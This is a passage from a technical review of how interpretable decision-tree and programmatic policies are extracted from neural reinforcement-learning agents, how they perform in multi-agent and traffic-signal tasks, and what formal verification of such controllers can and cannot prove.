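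Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program succeeded because it drove slowly. They retrained the networks with a reward that put half as much weight on speed. Of the 13 networks that learned the easier track, 76% finished one of its two unseen tracks and 69% finished the other. All four networks that learned the harder track finished both of its unseen tracks. Training became unreliable, since 28 of the 45 networks never learned their own track, but the result still weakens the case that programs transfer better because they are programs.

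### Learning the symbolic policy directly

Extraction searches for the tree or program most like the expert, which may not be the best one. In the corridor, the better of the two simple policies rarely chose the same action as the expert. PROPEL, a successor to Verma and colleagues' method, addresses this by adjusting the expert, keeping the network close to what the program can express while both are learning. Another approach is to do without the expert and search for the symbolic policy with the highest reward.

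The evidence on direct search is mixed. On the pole-balancing task, Bastani and colleagues found that an older method that learns a tree policy from reward reached only 104.3 of 200 points after 200,000 episodes, while VIPER's three-node tree scored 200. In Takeaway, Otero and colleagues' direct search for a ranking of arguments clearly beat extraction, but the extraction used logs without relabelling.

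LEAPS, a 2021 method, learns whole programs directly. It generates random programs in a small language and trains a network to place them on a map where programs with similar behaviour lie close together. It then searches the map for the point whose program earns the most reward. Its test was Karel, a grid world in which a simulated robot walks about and handles markers. Rajabpour and colleagues compared LEAPS's published results with neural policies, which had also trained on small grids. These are the scores on grids of 100 × 100 cells, where 1 is a complete success:

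| Task | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network that sees adjacent cells and its last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The original comparison used networks that had a full view of the grid or a more complicated design, and the programs appeared far better. A simple network with the programs' narrow view did at least as well on every task in that comparison. Programs did better than networks when the task needed an explicit memory structure. In a sparse maze, a search algorithm written by a language model solved every test, while a neural policy scored about 0.1. However, the algorithm assumed that the agent could jump between distant cells.

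A symbolic agent will therefore not necessarily behave better than a network in new conditions. Rajabpour and colleagues' parking task suggests a narrower advantage, which is that a perfect training record may be a better sign of success in new conditions for a symbolic policy than for a network. A car had to leave a parking space, and the test spaces were tighter than those in training. The symbolic policies were state machines, which switch between a few fixed manoeuvres. On average they solved 16% of the test cases and the networks solved 18%, so both did poorly. Six of the 15 networks solved all 100 training cases, but none solved all 100 test cases. Only two of the 30 state machines solved every training case, and two, apparently the same ones, solved every test case. This could be useful because an engineer needs only one good policy, but with just two successes, the experiment should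 be repeated on a larger scale before anyone relies on it.

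## How well does a team perform when one or all of its agents are replaced?

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER for a single agent. An engineer who applies it to a team by extracting one decision tree at a time trains each tree alongside expert teammates, which prepares it well for partial replacement. Under full replacement, each tree has to work with other trees, which make mistakes the experts never made.

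Suppose warehouse robots A and B often reach a crossing together, and each robot's network stops it if the other keeps coming. A small decision tree that replaces A's network may leave out this rule, because B's network always stops B in time. B's tree may leave it out for the same reason. Either tree works well alongside the other robot's network, but if the engineer installs both trees, the robots collide.

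Errors also accumulate across a team. In Farooq and Iqbal's drone experiments, fidelity fell from 98.2% in teams of three to 96.8% in teams of seven. If the drones' errors were independent, every tree would match its network in about 95% of turns in the smaller team but only 80% in the larger one. In teams of five, 68% of the disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, which is when the drones most need to coordinate.

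### IVIPER: each tree learns beside experts

Milani and colleagues adapted VIPER to teams in two ways. The simpler algorithm, IVIPER, runs VIPER separately for each agent while neural experts control the other agents.

The experts came from MADDPG, a training method in which each agent acts on its own observations but has a critic that sees more. The critic is a second network, used only in training, that estimates the agent's Q-value from all the agents' observations and actions. IVIPER uses it to weight each situation x:

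wᵢ(x) = Vᵢ(x) − min Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ).

The minimum is over agent i's own actions aᵢ, and a*₋ᵢ stands for the actions that the other agents' experts choose. The weight therefore measures how much agent i could lose by acting badly while all its teammates act well. Milani and colleagues recommend IVIPER when only one agent needs a tree or when the agents don't have to coordinate. They expect it to perform worst with shallow trees, which have little room for rules about teammates.

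### MAVIPER: the trees grow together

MAVIPER runs the latest trees as a team in every round, so its training data come from situations that a fully symbolic team reaches. Its weight also allows for unexpected actions by teammates, because it averages agent i's possible loss over every action its teammates could take instead of fixing their actions at the experts' choices.

This example uses invented Q-values for robot A. Robots A and B are each one cell from the empty crossing, and both experts would wait because the aisles beyond it are busy.

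| B's action | Q if A waits | Q if A moves forward | Loss from A's worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Move forward | 9 | −41 | 50 |

IVIPER assumes that B waits, so it gives this situation a weight of 0.5, and errors here count little when A's tree is trained. MAVIPER averages the two rows and gives it a weight of 25.25. However, the critic has to estimate values for combinations of actions that the experts rarely took, so some of its estimates may be inaccurate.

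MAVIPER also predicts how the other trees will act once they are complete. It adds one level to each agent's tree in turn, so that no tree gets far ahead, and chooses each new test as follows:

1. For every situation in the training data, predict the action of each agent's finished tree. Since the real trees are still incomplete, the algorithm fits a temporary tree to the data at the current node and uses its answer.
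2. Discard the situation if too few of the predicted actions match the experts' actions.
3. Choose the test that best separates the expert's actions in the remaining data.

In the experiments, MAVIPER discarded a situation if more than one agent was wrong. Milani and colleagues reason that one agent's correct action achieves little if its teammates get theirs wrong. That makes sense when a team has to cover several targets, but the rule is doubtful for safety. If two robots are about to enter the crossing by mistake, the third robot's decision to brake may prevent a worse accident, and MAVIPER may have removed that situation from its training data.

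### The experiments

Milani and colleagues tested both algorithms in three small simulated worlds in which agents move around a plane for 25 steps:

- In physical deception, two defenders protect two targets from one adversary. Only the defenders know which target is the true one. They succeed if they split up and cover both, and the adversary succeeds if it reaches the true target.
- In cooperative navigation, three agents spread out to cover three targets and try not to collide.
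- In predator-prey, two slow predators chase two faster prey around two obstacles. The score is the number of times a predator touches a prey.

The trees had a depth of at most 6, and so at most 64 leaves. Milani and colleagues ran each algorithm with 10 random seeds and evaluated the results over 100 episodes. They compared the algorithms with behaviour cloning and with fitted Q-iteration, an older method that learns a tree of Q-values.

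To test partial replacement, Milani and colleagues replaced one agent with a decision tree and kept experts in all the other roles. At depth 6, MAVIPER's average performance ratio was above 0.75 in all three worlds. IVIPER's was too, except for the adversary in physical deception. That exception is little evidence about coordination, because the adversary has no teammates and, as they note, the two algorithms are then the same method. The difference may be due to chance or to the length of training, which in this world stopped after 50 rounds for IVIPER but could run for 100 for MAVIPER.

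Coordination had little effect on most of these results. In cooperative navigation, a single tree performed about equally well whichever method produced it. Among the predators, only MAVIPER came close to expert performance at depth 2, but IVIPER did about as well as MAVIPER at depths 4 and 6. So if the teammates remain experts, IVIPER is usually good enough and takes less compute.

### Replacing the whole team

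Replacing the whole team produced much larger differences between the algorithms than replacing one agent. The scores below are for teams in which depth-4 trees replaced every agent, while the opposing team kept its neural experts.

| Team replaced | Experts | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders: success rate | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Predators: touches per episode (higher is better) | 2.54 | 1.37 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
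| Prey: touches per episode (lower is better) | 2.54 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 5.82 |

The defenders' performance ratio was 0.84 with MAVIPER and 0.36 with IVIPER. Individually, IVIPER's defenders had a ratio above 0.75 at depth 6. The difference in depth may explain some of the drop, but MAVIPER's defenders had the higher joint success rate at every depth tested. The predators lost nearly half their touches even with MAVIPER, so growing the trees together did not preserve all of their teamwork. The prey lost little, probably because escaping requires less cooperation than hunting.

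In cooperative navigation, MAVIPER's full teams did significantly better than all the others at every tree depth, although its trees had no clear advantage individually. This is the best evidence that MAVIPER preserves coordination. In predator-prey, its lead over IVIPER was statistically significant only for prey at depth 2 and predators at depth 4.

To find out why the two algorithms differed, Milani and colleagues measured how much each defender's tree relied on each feature, using depth-4 trees from five of the runs. MAVIPER's first defender relied mostly on its position relative to target 2, and its second defender on its position relative to target 1. With IVIPER, both defenders relied mostly on their positions relative to the true target. A defender that barely uses the other target's position is unlikely to cover it, which fits IVIPER's low success rate.

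Two defenders who both head for the true target could also reveal it to the adversary. The evidence for this is weak. The neural adversary reached the true target in 62% of episodes against the neural defenders, 71% against MAVIPER's and 77% against IVIPER's, but with 100 trials per pairing, gaps of this size could easily arise by chance.

Another experiment removed MAVIPER's features one at a time. The defenders did worse without the prediction step or without the averaged weight, especially as a full team.

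### Varied opponents

In the two worlds with opponents, Milani and colleagues also played each team against opponents from all four tree-learning methods and against neural ones. These are averages over the five kinds of opponent:

| Team | Experts | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders: success rate | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Adversary: success rate | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
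| Predators: touches (higher is better) | 3.90 | 2.51 | 1.98 | 1.14 |
| Prey: touches (lower is better) | 1.11 | 1.76 | 2.16 | 2.36 |

MAVIPER was the best tree method for every team that had to cooperate. Its defenders succeeded in 76% to 79% of episodes against every kind of adversary, including a very weak one. This suggests that their score depends mainly on how well they split up and little on how well they resist an attack. No tree adversary did better than 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two targets. The neural adversary evidently learned something from the defenders' movements, a skill that was lost entirely in extraction at depth 4.

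All these opponents had finished training before they met the trees. An opponent that adapts to a replaced agent is a harder test.

### HYDRAVIPER: coordination at lower cost

MAVIPER is slow because it repeatedly fits temporary trees to predict the final ones. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduced HYDRAVIPER, which instead coordinates the trees through their training data. It averages the Q-values of all the agents in a team, then weights each situation by how much higher that average is for the experts' joint action than for the worst joint action the team could take. The algorithm fits each tree in the team separately, but on the same weighted sample.

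In the crossing example, suppose B's Q-values mirror A's. The team's average is 9.5 if both wait and −41 if both drive in, so the situation gets a weight of 50.5 for both trees. Each tree is then likely to learn the rule even though neither predicts what the other will do.

HYDRAVIPER also uses fewer simulated episodes, partly because of how it collects training data. It weights each situation by how much the team's choice of action matters, and discards those with little or no weight. Chen and colleagues prove that a situation with zero weight in one round has zero weight in every later round, because the weights depend only on the experts. After the first round, the algorithm therefore collects only enough new episodes to replace what it discarded. This leaves more episodes for later rounds, when the trees are closer to their final form and reach more relevant situations.

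The other saving comes when the algorithm chooses among the 100 sets of trees that its rounds produce. IVIPER and MAVIPER test every candidate in the same number of episodes. HYDRAVIPER tests each a few times and then repeatedly picks the candidate m with the highest value of

μₘ + √(c · ln B / nₘ),

where μₘ is the candidate's average score so far, nₘ is the number of episodes it has played, B is the total budget, and c sets how much to favour candidates with few tests. Poor candidates soon stop using up episodes. The theory behind this rule limits the number of wasted tests, but in cooperative navigation it requires c to be about 220. Chen and colleagues used 4 because it worked better, so the theoretical limit doesn't apply to their results.

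### Traffic signals

Chen and colleagues ran HYDRAVIPER on physical deception, cooperative navigation and two simulated road corridors. The Cologne corridor has three intersections with traffic lights and 4,494 vehicles in a morning rush hour, and the Ingolstadt corridor has seven intersections and 3,031 vehicles in an afternoon hour. Each agent controls one intersection by choosing which lanes get a green light. Trees of depth at most 4 replaced every agent in the team. The small budget in the table is a fifth of the full number of episodes in the first two tasks and a tenth in the traffic tasks.

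| Task | Experts | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation: penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 | 144.8 |
| Physical deception: defenders' reward (higher is better) | 8.19 | 6.94 | 7.74 | 7.72 | 7.12 |
| Cologne: queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Ingolstadt: queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 21.9 |

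HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER in the first two tasks and took far less time. In cooperative navigation, it needed 3.4 minutes instead of 5.9 hours. In Ingolstadt, it took 3.1 hours, compared with 14.5 for MAVIPER and 21 for IVIPER. These times don't include training the neural experts.

In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees had queues 14% shorter than the experts', and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. In Cologne the intervals overlap, so the trees' lead there is uncertain. The trees may have done better because HYDRAVIPER tests many candidates and picks the best, an extra round of selection that the experts may not have had. MAVIPER's advantage in the small worlds did not carry over to traffic. It had the longest average queues in both cities, although its intervals overlap IVIPER's.

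Behaviour cloning produced average traffic queues of 138 in Cologne and 169 in Ingolstadt, over seven times as long as the experts'. This supports the earlier evidence that a tree needs to learn from the states its own actions lead to.

### Dividing a large team

To find the worst joint action, HYDRAVIPER has to check every combination of the team's actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. The seven traffic signals in Ingolstadt have 1,944 combinations. HYDRAVIPER can reduce the number it checks by dividing the agents into groups and checking combinations only within each group. To form the groups, it represents the agents as a network, with stronger links between agents that are closer together. It then uses METIS, a standard program, to divide the network into parts of similar size while breaking as few strong links as possible. For traffic,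 it uses the road map as the network.

Splitting the Ingolstadt signals into groups of three and four reduced the largest number of combinations to 72 and cut the running time by 20%, without lengthening the queues. Random groups did worse, so keeping neighbouring signals together matters.

But dividing the team partly restores the problem HYDRAVIPER was meant to solve. The algorithm computes a group's weights and selects its final trees as if the agents outside the group were still experts. In a full replacement they will be trees too, so coordination could fail between groups. Splitting the Ingolstadt team in two did no visible harm, but a city divided into fifty groups would have many more boundaries where this could happen.

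### Work from 2026

Chen and colleagues believed that their seven signals were the largest coordinated team anyone had used for interpretable multi-agent learning. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers networks as large as a Manhattan grid of 16 by 3 intersections. Xie, Zhang and colleagues extract a short formula that scores each phase, a set of traffic movements that can safely have a green light together. Every intersection uses the same formula, adds its own fixed correction for each phase, and gives the green light to the phase with the highest total.

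A language model proposes and revises the formulas. The search rates each one by F + P, where F is its fidelity to the expert and P is a performance score. P equals 1 if average travel time is no longer than the expert's, and falls as travel time rises beyond that. To compute P, the search runs the formula at all the intersections at once, so it tests full replacement before it selects a formula.

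Xie and colleagues tried six versions of five neural controllers on 35 combinations of road network and traffic flow. When they fitted a separate formula to each combination, average travel time improved for four of the six versions. The formulas had an advantage in this comparison because the search had chosen them using travel time in the same simulated environment.

*Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which humanoid robots and people carry an object together, and a decision tree can replace a neural network without changes to the other components. The trees' task is easier than in Milani and colleagues' simulated worlds. Each carrier receives its partner's position and velocity, and its policy only makes limited adjustments to a planned movement. A separate controller handles balance and stops the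 robot's base if it gets too close to an obstacle.

A symbolic agent can also predict its teammates' behaviour while acting, whereas MAVIPER makes predictions only during training. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Removing predictions of the partner's behaviour lowered the average team reward in all ten comparisons, by 1% to 10%. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between games, but their consistency suggests that prediction helps.

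### Average scores and safety

These comparisons all use average scores, and the result can depend on which score is used. When Milani and colleagues measured the defenders' reward instead of their success rate, behaviour cloning produced the best individual defenders at depth 6. The reward depends partly on how the adversary plays, so a weak defender can still earn a good reward. Chen and colleagues also used reward for this task, which may be why IVIPER's full team looks much better in their results, with a ratio of 0.85, than when judged by its success rate of 0.32.

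An average can also hide events that matter for safety. Milani and colleagues' main score for cooperative navigation counts only the distances to the targets, not collisions. Chen and colleagues' penalty combines the distances with one point per agent for each collision. The 22-point gap between HYDRAVIPER's trees and the experts could therefore come from longer distances, about 22 more collision penalties, or both. In traffic, the average queue can shrink while drivers on one side road wait a very long time.

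None of the experiments with IVIPER, MAVIPER or HYDRAVIPER verified a property, although the papers on these methods give verification as a reason for using trees. Xie and colleagues do check each formula against rules of traffic control, such as how a phase's score should respond to more traffic. But they do this before adding the corrections for each intersection, and a large enough correction could keep one phase from ever getting a green light.

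Farooq and Iqbal verified properties of a team, and their trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The two failures concerned teamwork. The tree-controlled drones had a 43.8% probability of capturing every target, below the required 50%, and they did not divide into distinct roles often enough. The original neural drones captured every target in only 48.2% of simulated episodes, so copying was not the main cause of the first failure.

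Chen and colleagues' trees are small enough that similar checks should be practical. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, so a person could examine every path by hand. Three such trees have at most 4,096 combinations of leaves, which a computer can list almost instantly. But to prove that the three agents never collide, an engineer would also need a model of how they move and the situations they start in.

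## What can be proved about a symbolic agent, and what does the proof assume?

Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a tree extracted with VIPER never loses at Pong, using a model of how everything moves and a set of starting situations. They could not do this for the Atari game because they had no mathematical description of its motion, so they wrote a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces off the top, the sides and the paddle at the bottom without losing speed, and the player loses if the paddle misses the ball.

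### The Pong proof

Five numbers describe the state of this game: the ball's horizontal position and height, its horizontal and vertical velocity, and the paddle's position. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle extends 4 units to each side of its centre, and the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step.

The proof works because the game and the tree are both piecewise linear. Between bounces, the ball's next position is its current position plus velocity, and a bounce only reverses the sign of a velocity. Each leaf of the tree chooses left, right or stay, which moves the paddle by a fixed amount. The game and the tree together divide the possible states into a finite number of regions, and in each region a linear formula gives the next state.

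Bastani and colleagues turned this into one long logical statement with three parts:

- Start: the ball is in the upper half of the screen, at a height between 10 and 20.
- Motion: for each of the next 40 steps, if the previous state lies in a certain region, the new state follows from that region's formula.
- Claim: at one of those steps, the ball is back in the upper half.

The slowest ball needs at most 40 steps to cross the full height of the screen twice. A ball that the paddle misses never comes back up, so the claim fails only if the tree loses. Each return to the upper half restores the starting condition, so the same argument applies again, and a proof about 40 steps covers a game of any length. A condition that is always restored in this way is called an inductive invariant.

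The team checked the claim with Z3, a solver that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. They had Z3 search for a counterexample, which would be a game that starts in the upper half, follows the rules of motion and never returns there. If no such game exists, the claim holds for every permitted position and speed. If one exists, Z3 returns it.

This is how Bastani and colleagues found the position from which the 31-node tree can lose, despite its perfect test score. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. They averaged the neural expert's score over 50 games. If they also tested the tree on 50 games, a perfect record would still be compatible with a loss rate of nearly 6% at 95% confidence.

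Z3 then proved that either repair alone, the added test at the top of the tree or the longer paddle, ensures that the tree never loses. Every check took less than five seconds. The longer paddle changes the game rather than the agent, so this kind of repair helps only an engineer who can change the environment, for example by widening a robot's gripper or lowering its speed limit.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

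The pole-balancing task was harder to verify. The equations of motion for a pole on a cart contain sines and cosines, so Bastani and colleagues replaced them with a linear approximation that is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. They also had no inductive invariant, so they limited the claim to the first ten steps. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for those ten steps from every starting state in a small range.

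The proof covers 5% of a test game, which lasted 200 steps. König, Marton and colleagues (*VESPA*, 2026) examined what can happen in the rest. They trained 21 new trees with VIPER on the standard version of the task, in which the cart must also stay on its track, and selected three that scored almost perfectly. All three passed verification for ten steps, but none passed for 200. For two of them, they found actual starting positions from which the pole falls or the cart leaves the track before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions, so a test of 1,000 games would have had about one chance in 8,000 of including a failure.

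König and colleagues used reachability analysis, which tracks a whole set of states one step at a time. Suppose a warehouse robot stands between 1.5 and 3 cells from an occupied crossing. Its tree moves it one cell forward if the distance is more than 2 and otherwise makes it wait. The verifier splits the range at 2. A robot in the nearer part stays where it is, and a robot in the farther part moves to between 1 and 2 cells away. After one step, every possible position is between 1 and 2 cells from the crossing. The tree always makes the robot wait there, so it never gets closer than one cell.

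In cart-pole, the sets are four-dimensional boxes, and they take longer to settle. At every step, the tree's cutoffs slice each box into pieces, and the verifier moves each piece and encloses the result in a new box. The new box may be slightly too large, so an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm, though a "safe" verdict is still a proof. The number of boxes also grows until the computer runs out of memory.

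An engineer can avoid the accumulated error by writing all the steps into a single formula, as Bastani and colleagues did, but the formula grows with every step. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares this approach with working through short stretches and notes that the latter is often more tractable, although its reachable sets can become much too large.

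A failed proof can also help improve the tree. König and colleagues trace each unsafe box back several steps, to a point where the agent might still have avoided the failure, and start half of the new training episodes there. They then verify the retrained tree and repeat the process. They applied this to trees that had learned directly from reward. In cart-pole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. No tree reached 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory.

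The method did better on Mountain Car, where the car has to reach the top of the hill within 200 steps, and 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof covering every starting position. The counterexamples were only partly responsible, because 46 of 60 runs also succeeded when the team retrained and rechecked the trees in the same way but used ordinary starting positions instead of counterexamples.

### Stability without a time limit

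Bastani and colleagues proved that a cart-pole controller is stable, a property that has no time limit. A controller is stable if it brings the system back to its target from every state in some region around that target. The proof requires a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and always decreasing as the system moves. It behaves like the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest.

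The first attempt failed for both the tree and the neural expert because the reward only required the pole not to fall, so both could earn a perfect score while letting it wobble. The team then extracted a tree from a classical controller that is stable near the target by design. This tree has three nodes, and each leaf contains a linear formula for the force on the cart.

The solver took 3.9 seconds to prove stability for all states in which all four variables are within 0.03 of their target values. The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the physics. It covers only states that stay within the leaf containing the target, so it applies to that leaf's linear controller and not to the rest of the tree.

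### One decision at a time

An engineer can still check individual decisions without a model of movement. One property to check is robustness, which is how far an observation can shift before the decision changes. Bastani and colleagues measured it in their decision trees for Pong. It is easy to compute because each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region of observations. The verifier measures the distance from the current observation to every leaf region with a different action, and the shortest distance is the robustness. A sensor error smaller than that distance won't change the decision, but the decision may still be a bad one.

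Checking the 769-node tree took under 3 seconds per position. Bastani and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same game and checked it at the same five positions with Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017. Four positions took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had no result after an hour. Reluplex can only test whether a given shift is small enough, so each position required several runs, and the results were accurate to 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

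These comparisons date from 2018, and network verifiers have improved much since then. Most leading tools now use bound propagation, which calculates a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer, much like moving boxes through a tree. The ranges can be too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1 and a network subtracts one copy of x from another, the result is always 0, but a tool that treats the two copies separately will compute a range of −1 to 1. Better tools track how the units depend on one another, and split the inputs into smaller ranges when the bounds are still too loose. Graphics processors let them handle many ranges at once.

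The benchmarks in an annual competition show what size of problem researchers now give these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes them. One of the oldest is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per check. The organisers chose that limit to fit the whole benchmark into six hours, so it does not show how fast the tools are.

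The competition also includes much larger networks, such as an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For that classifier, the task is to show that changes to between one and all of an image's pixels don't change its label, which is a narrower question than whether a controller is safe.

Marzari and colleagues compared several tools on networks trained by reinforcement learning. Many performed about equally well on ACAS Xu, but on the other tasks bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers as the number of checks grew. Finding every input that leads to an unsafe action takes more computation than checking one situation. One method that never labels a safe input as unsafe took 32 seconds on a cart-pole network, 85 on a lunar lander and 656 on a formation-flying task, and found only 75% to 79% of the unsafe region in each. Such a method is useful for finding faults, but it can't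 prove that there are no others.

### How much of the advantage remains

Replacing a small network with a symbolic model now offers little extra benefit for verifying a single decision based on a few symbolic inputs. A tree is still faster to check, but saving a minute or two hardly matters for a controller that will be in service for years.

A tree's advantage over a network is larger when the proof has to cover many steps, because the tree's cutoffs split a box of states exactly, while a verifier usually has to approximate the network again at every step. But using a tree doesn't by itself make a long proof easy. König and colleagues ran into memory problems with only four state variables.

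A verifier can also use a safety certificate, which requires examining only one step of a network instead of following it through many. The certificate is a function that marks out a set of states. Every state in the set is safe, and the agent's next step from any of them leads to another state in the set. An agent that starts in the set therefore stays safe forever. This is the same idea as the invariant in Pong.

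Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind with nine control tasks, each involving two to six state variables. It combines the certificate, the policy and the physics into a single network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Learned certificates therefore make long-term guarantees possible for some neural agents, but only if a suitable certificate can be found. Marzari and colleagues caution that these methods need extra modelling assumptions. There are also no standard benchmarks for verification over many steps, so nobody can yet say precisely how much better trees are.

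A smaller advantage of trees is that their arithmetic is simpler. A network adds up thousands of products, and rounding can give slightly different results on different machines. The competition tightened its rules in 2026 because a tolerance for rounding could make two contradictory verdicts both count as correct. A tree only compares numbers with cutoffs, but rounding can still affect the verifier's model of the physics. When König and colleagues removed redundant nodes from a tree, its actions stayed the same, but rounding slightly changed the number of steps they could prove.

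Every machine proof also assumes that the verifier is correct. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes problems with known answers to expose faulty tools. The second-place tool, vibecheck, was written over two months with an AI coding assistant. A solver bug would undermine a proof about a tree as much as one about a network, although an engineer can check a small tree by hand.

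### The model and the specification

A proof about behaviour over time applies to a model of the environment, and the real environment may differ. The Pong proof assumes that the ball never slows down and that its vertical speed never exceeds 2. The robot proof assumes that a forward move covers exactly one cell.

If a heavy load makes the robot slide a little, the verifier can allow for any distance from 0.9 to 1.1 cells. The robot then stays at least 0.9 cells from the crossing, so it is still safe. But if a wet floor makes it slide 2.5 cells, a robot that starts just over 2 cells away ends up in the crossing. The original proof is still mathematically correct, but its assumption about how far the robot moves is false in this warehouse.

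Allowing for a range of values only helps with errors engineers have thought of. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery agent that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contained no forklifts there. Delgrange suggests a verifier should mark such a route as uncertified. This would be less misleading than a proof based on a model with no data about the route, but the paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the idea.

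Proofs also depend on the specification. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies "the robot never enters an occupied crossing." The specification for Delgrange's delivery agent is better because it requires the agent to eventually deliver the package while always avoiding collisions, so the agent can't satisfy it by standing still.

A time limit in the specification can cause subtler problems. König and colleagues required safety for the first 200 steps of cart-pole but measured performance over up to 500. Retraining increased the number of steps they could prove safe, but the average score fell from 496 to 423, which they think is probably because the retraining episodes ended at step 200. The median was still 492, so most trees hardly changed and a few became much worse. The specification allowed this drop, so no verifier could have reported it as a fault.

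A solver can check whether an agent meets a specification, but people have to judge whether the specification says what they meant.

### From pixels to positions

The Atari tree receives the positions and movements of the ball and the paddle, not the image. Bastani and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable for safety-critical systems, and point out that most proofs need a model of movement written in the same terms anyway. Their argument is fair for a robot with reliable position sensors but weaker for one that finds the crossing with a camera, because errors in finding objects can do as much damage there as they did in Boxing.

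*Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) explains why perception is difficult to verify directly. A common type of vision network takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, of which there are about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰. It is also unclear what the specification would be, because nobody has mathematically defined which images show a lane marking across all possible kinds of road, paint and light.

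Hsieh's solution is to treat the camera and the vision network as a single component that turns the true situation into an estimate. The specification is then simple, since it only has to limit how far the estimate may be from the truth. The method has three main steps:

1. Find a limit on the perception error that would be small enough to keep the system safe.
2. Prove that the system is safe for every estimate within that limit.
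3. Run the real perception component many times and measure how often it stays within the limit.

The robot moves one cell forward if it measures a distance of more than 2 cells to the crossing. If the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.5 cells, the robot moves only when its true distance is more than 1.5 cells, so it ends up more than 0.5 cells from the crossing. By the same calculation, any error of up to one cell is safe. The engineer can then measure how often the camera is wrong by more than one cell.

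Hsieh applied the method to a lane-following car, a farm robot that drives between rows of corn, and a formation of drones, and used simulations to measure how well the limits matched the real perception components. This approach needs far less data than testing the whole system for accidents, because large perception errors are much more common than fatal crashes and every image provides a measurement. Hsieh cites an estimate that autonomous cars would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers.

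The result combines a proof with a statistical estimate, and even a low error rate can add up over many images. If the camera's error exceeds the limit in one image out of a thousand, and these errors are independent, a run of 200 images has an 18% chance of including at least one. Most would happen far from a crossing and do no harm. But real errors often occur together, for instance when sunlight shines into the lens for several seconds, so the engineer should measure errors over whole approaches to a crossing as well as in single images.

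This estimate comes from a sample, so it doesn't hold against an adversary, who can place a misleading sign or sticker where the camera will see it.

The proof can also include the perception network. Marta Kwiatkowska's group at the University of Oxford has developed neuro-symbolic stochastic games for this purpose. Each agent in these games uses a neural network to turn what it observes into one of a limited number of symbols, such as "crossing free" or "crossing occupied", and then makes its decisions symbolically. The network's output is the same throughout each of a finite number of regions of the environment, so an algorithm can reason about those regions instead of infinitely many positions. At the crossing, this would reveal every position from which the network mistakes an occupied cell for a free one, provided that the model includes what the robot observes from each position.

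A model of this kind is hard to build for a camera, because it has to describe the image the camera would take in every situation. One option is to train another neural network to generate the images. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a benchmark for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The benchmark joins an image generator and the neural controller into a single network with 203,000 parameters and only four inputs. Two of the inputs give the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two vary the surroundings. The task is to prove that the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula within each of 60 regions, with an average limit of 15 minutes per region.

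Reducing a camera image to four numbers makes such a check feasible, but the proof then applies only to images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce images of snow on the taxiway, the proof doesn't cover snowy days.

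## Does a proof about one agent hold for the whole system?

Suppose a warehouse has a one-lane crossing with room for a single robot. Robot A runs a symbolic policy, and robot B keeps its neural network. The robots take turns, so each sees the other's last move before making its own. An engineer has proved that A enters only when the crossing is clear. The warehouse needs a stronger property, that two robots are never inside at once.

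The proof about A doesn't establish that A and B are never in the crossing together. A can enter a clear crossing, and B can drive in after it on the next turn. If B may do anything, A can avoid sharing the crossing only by never entering it.

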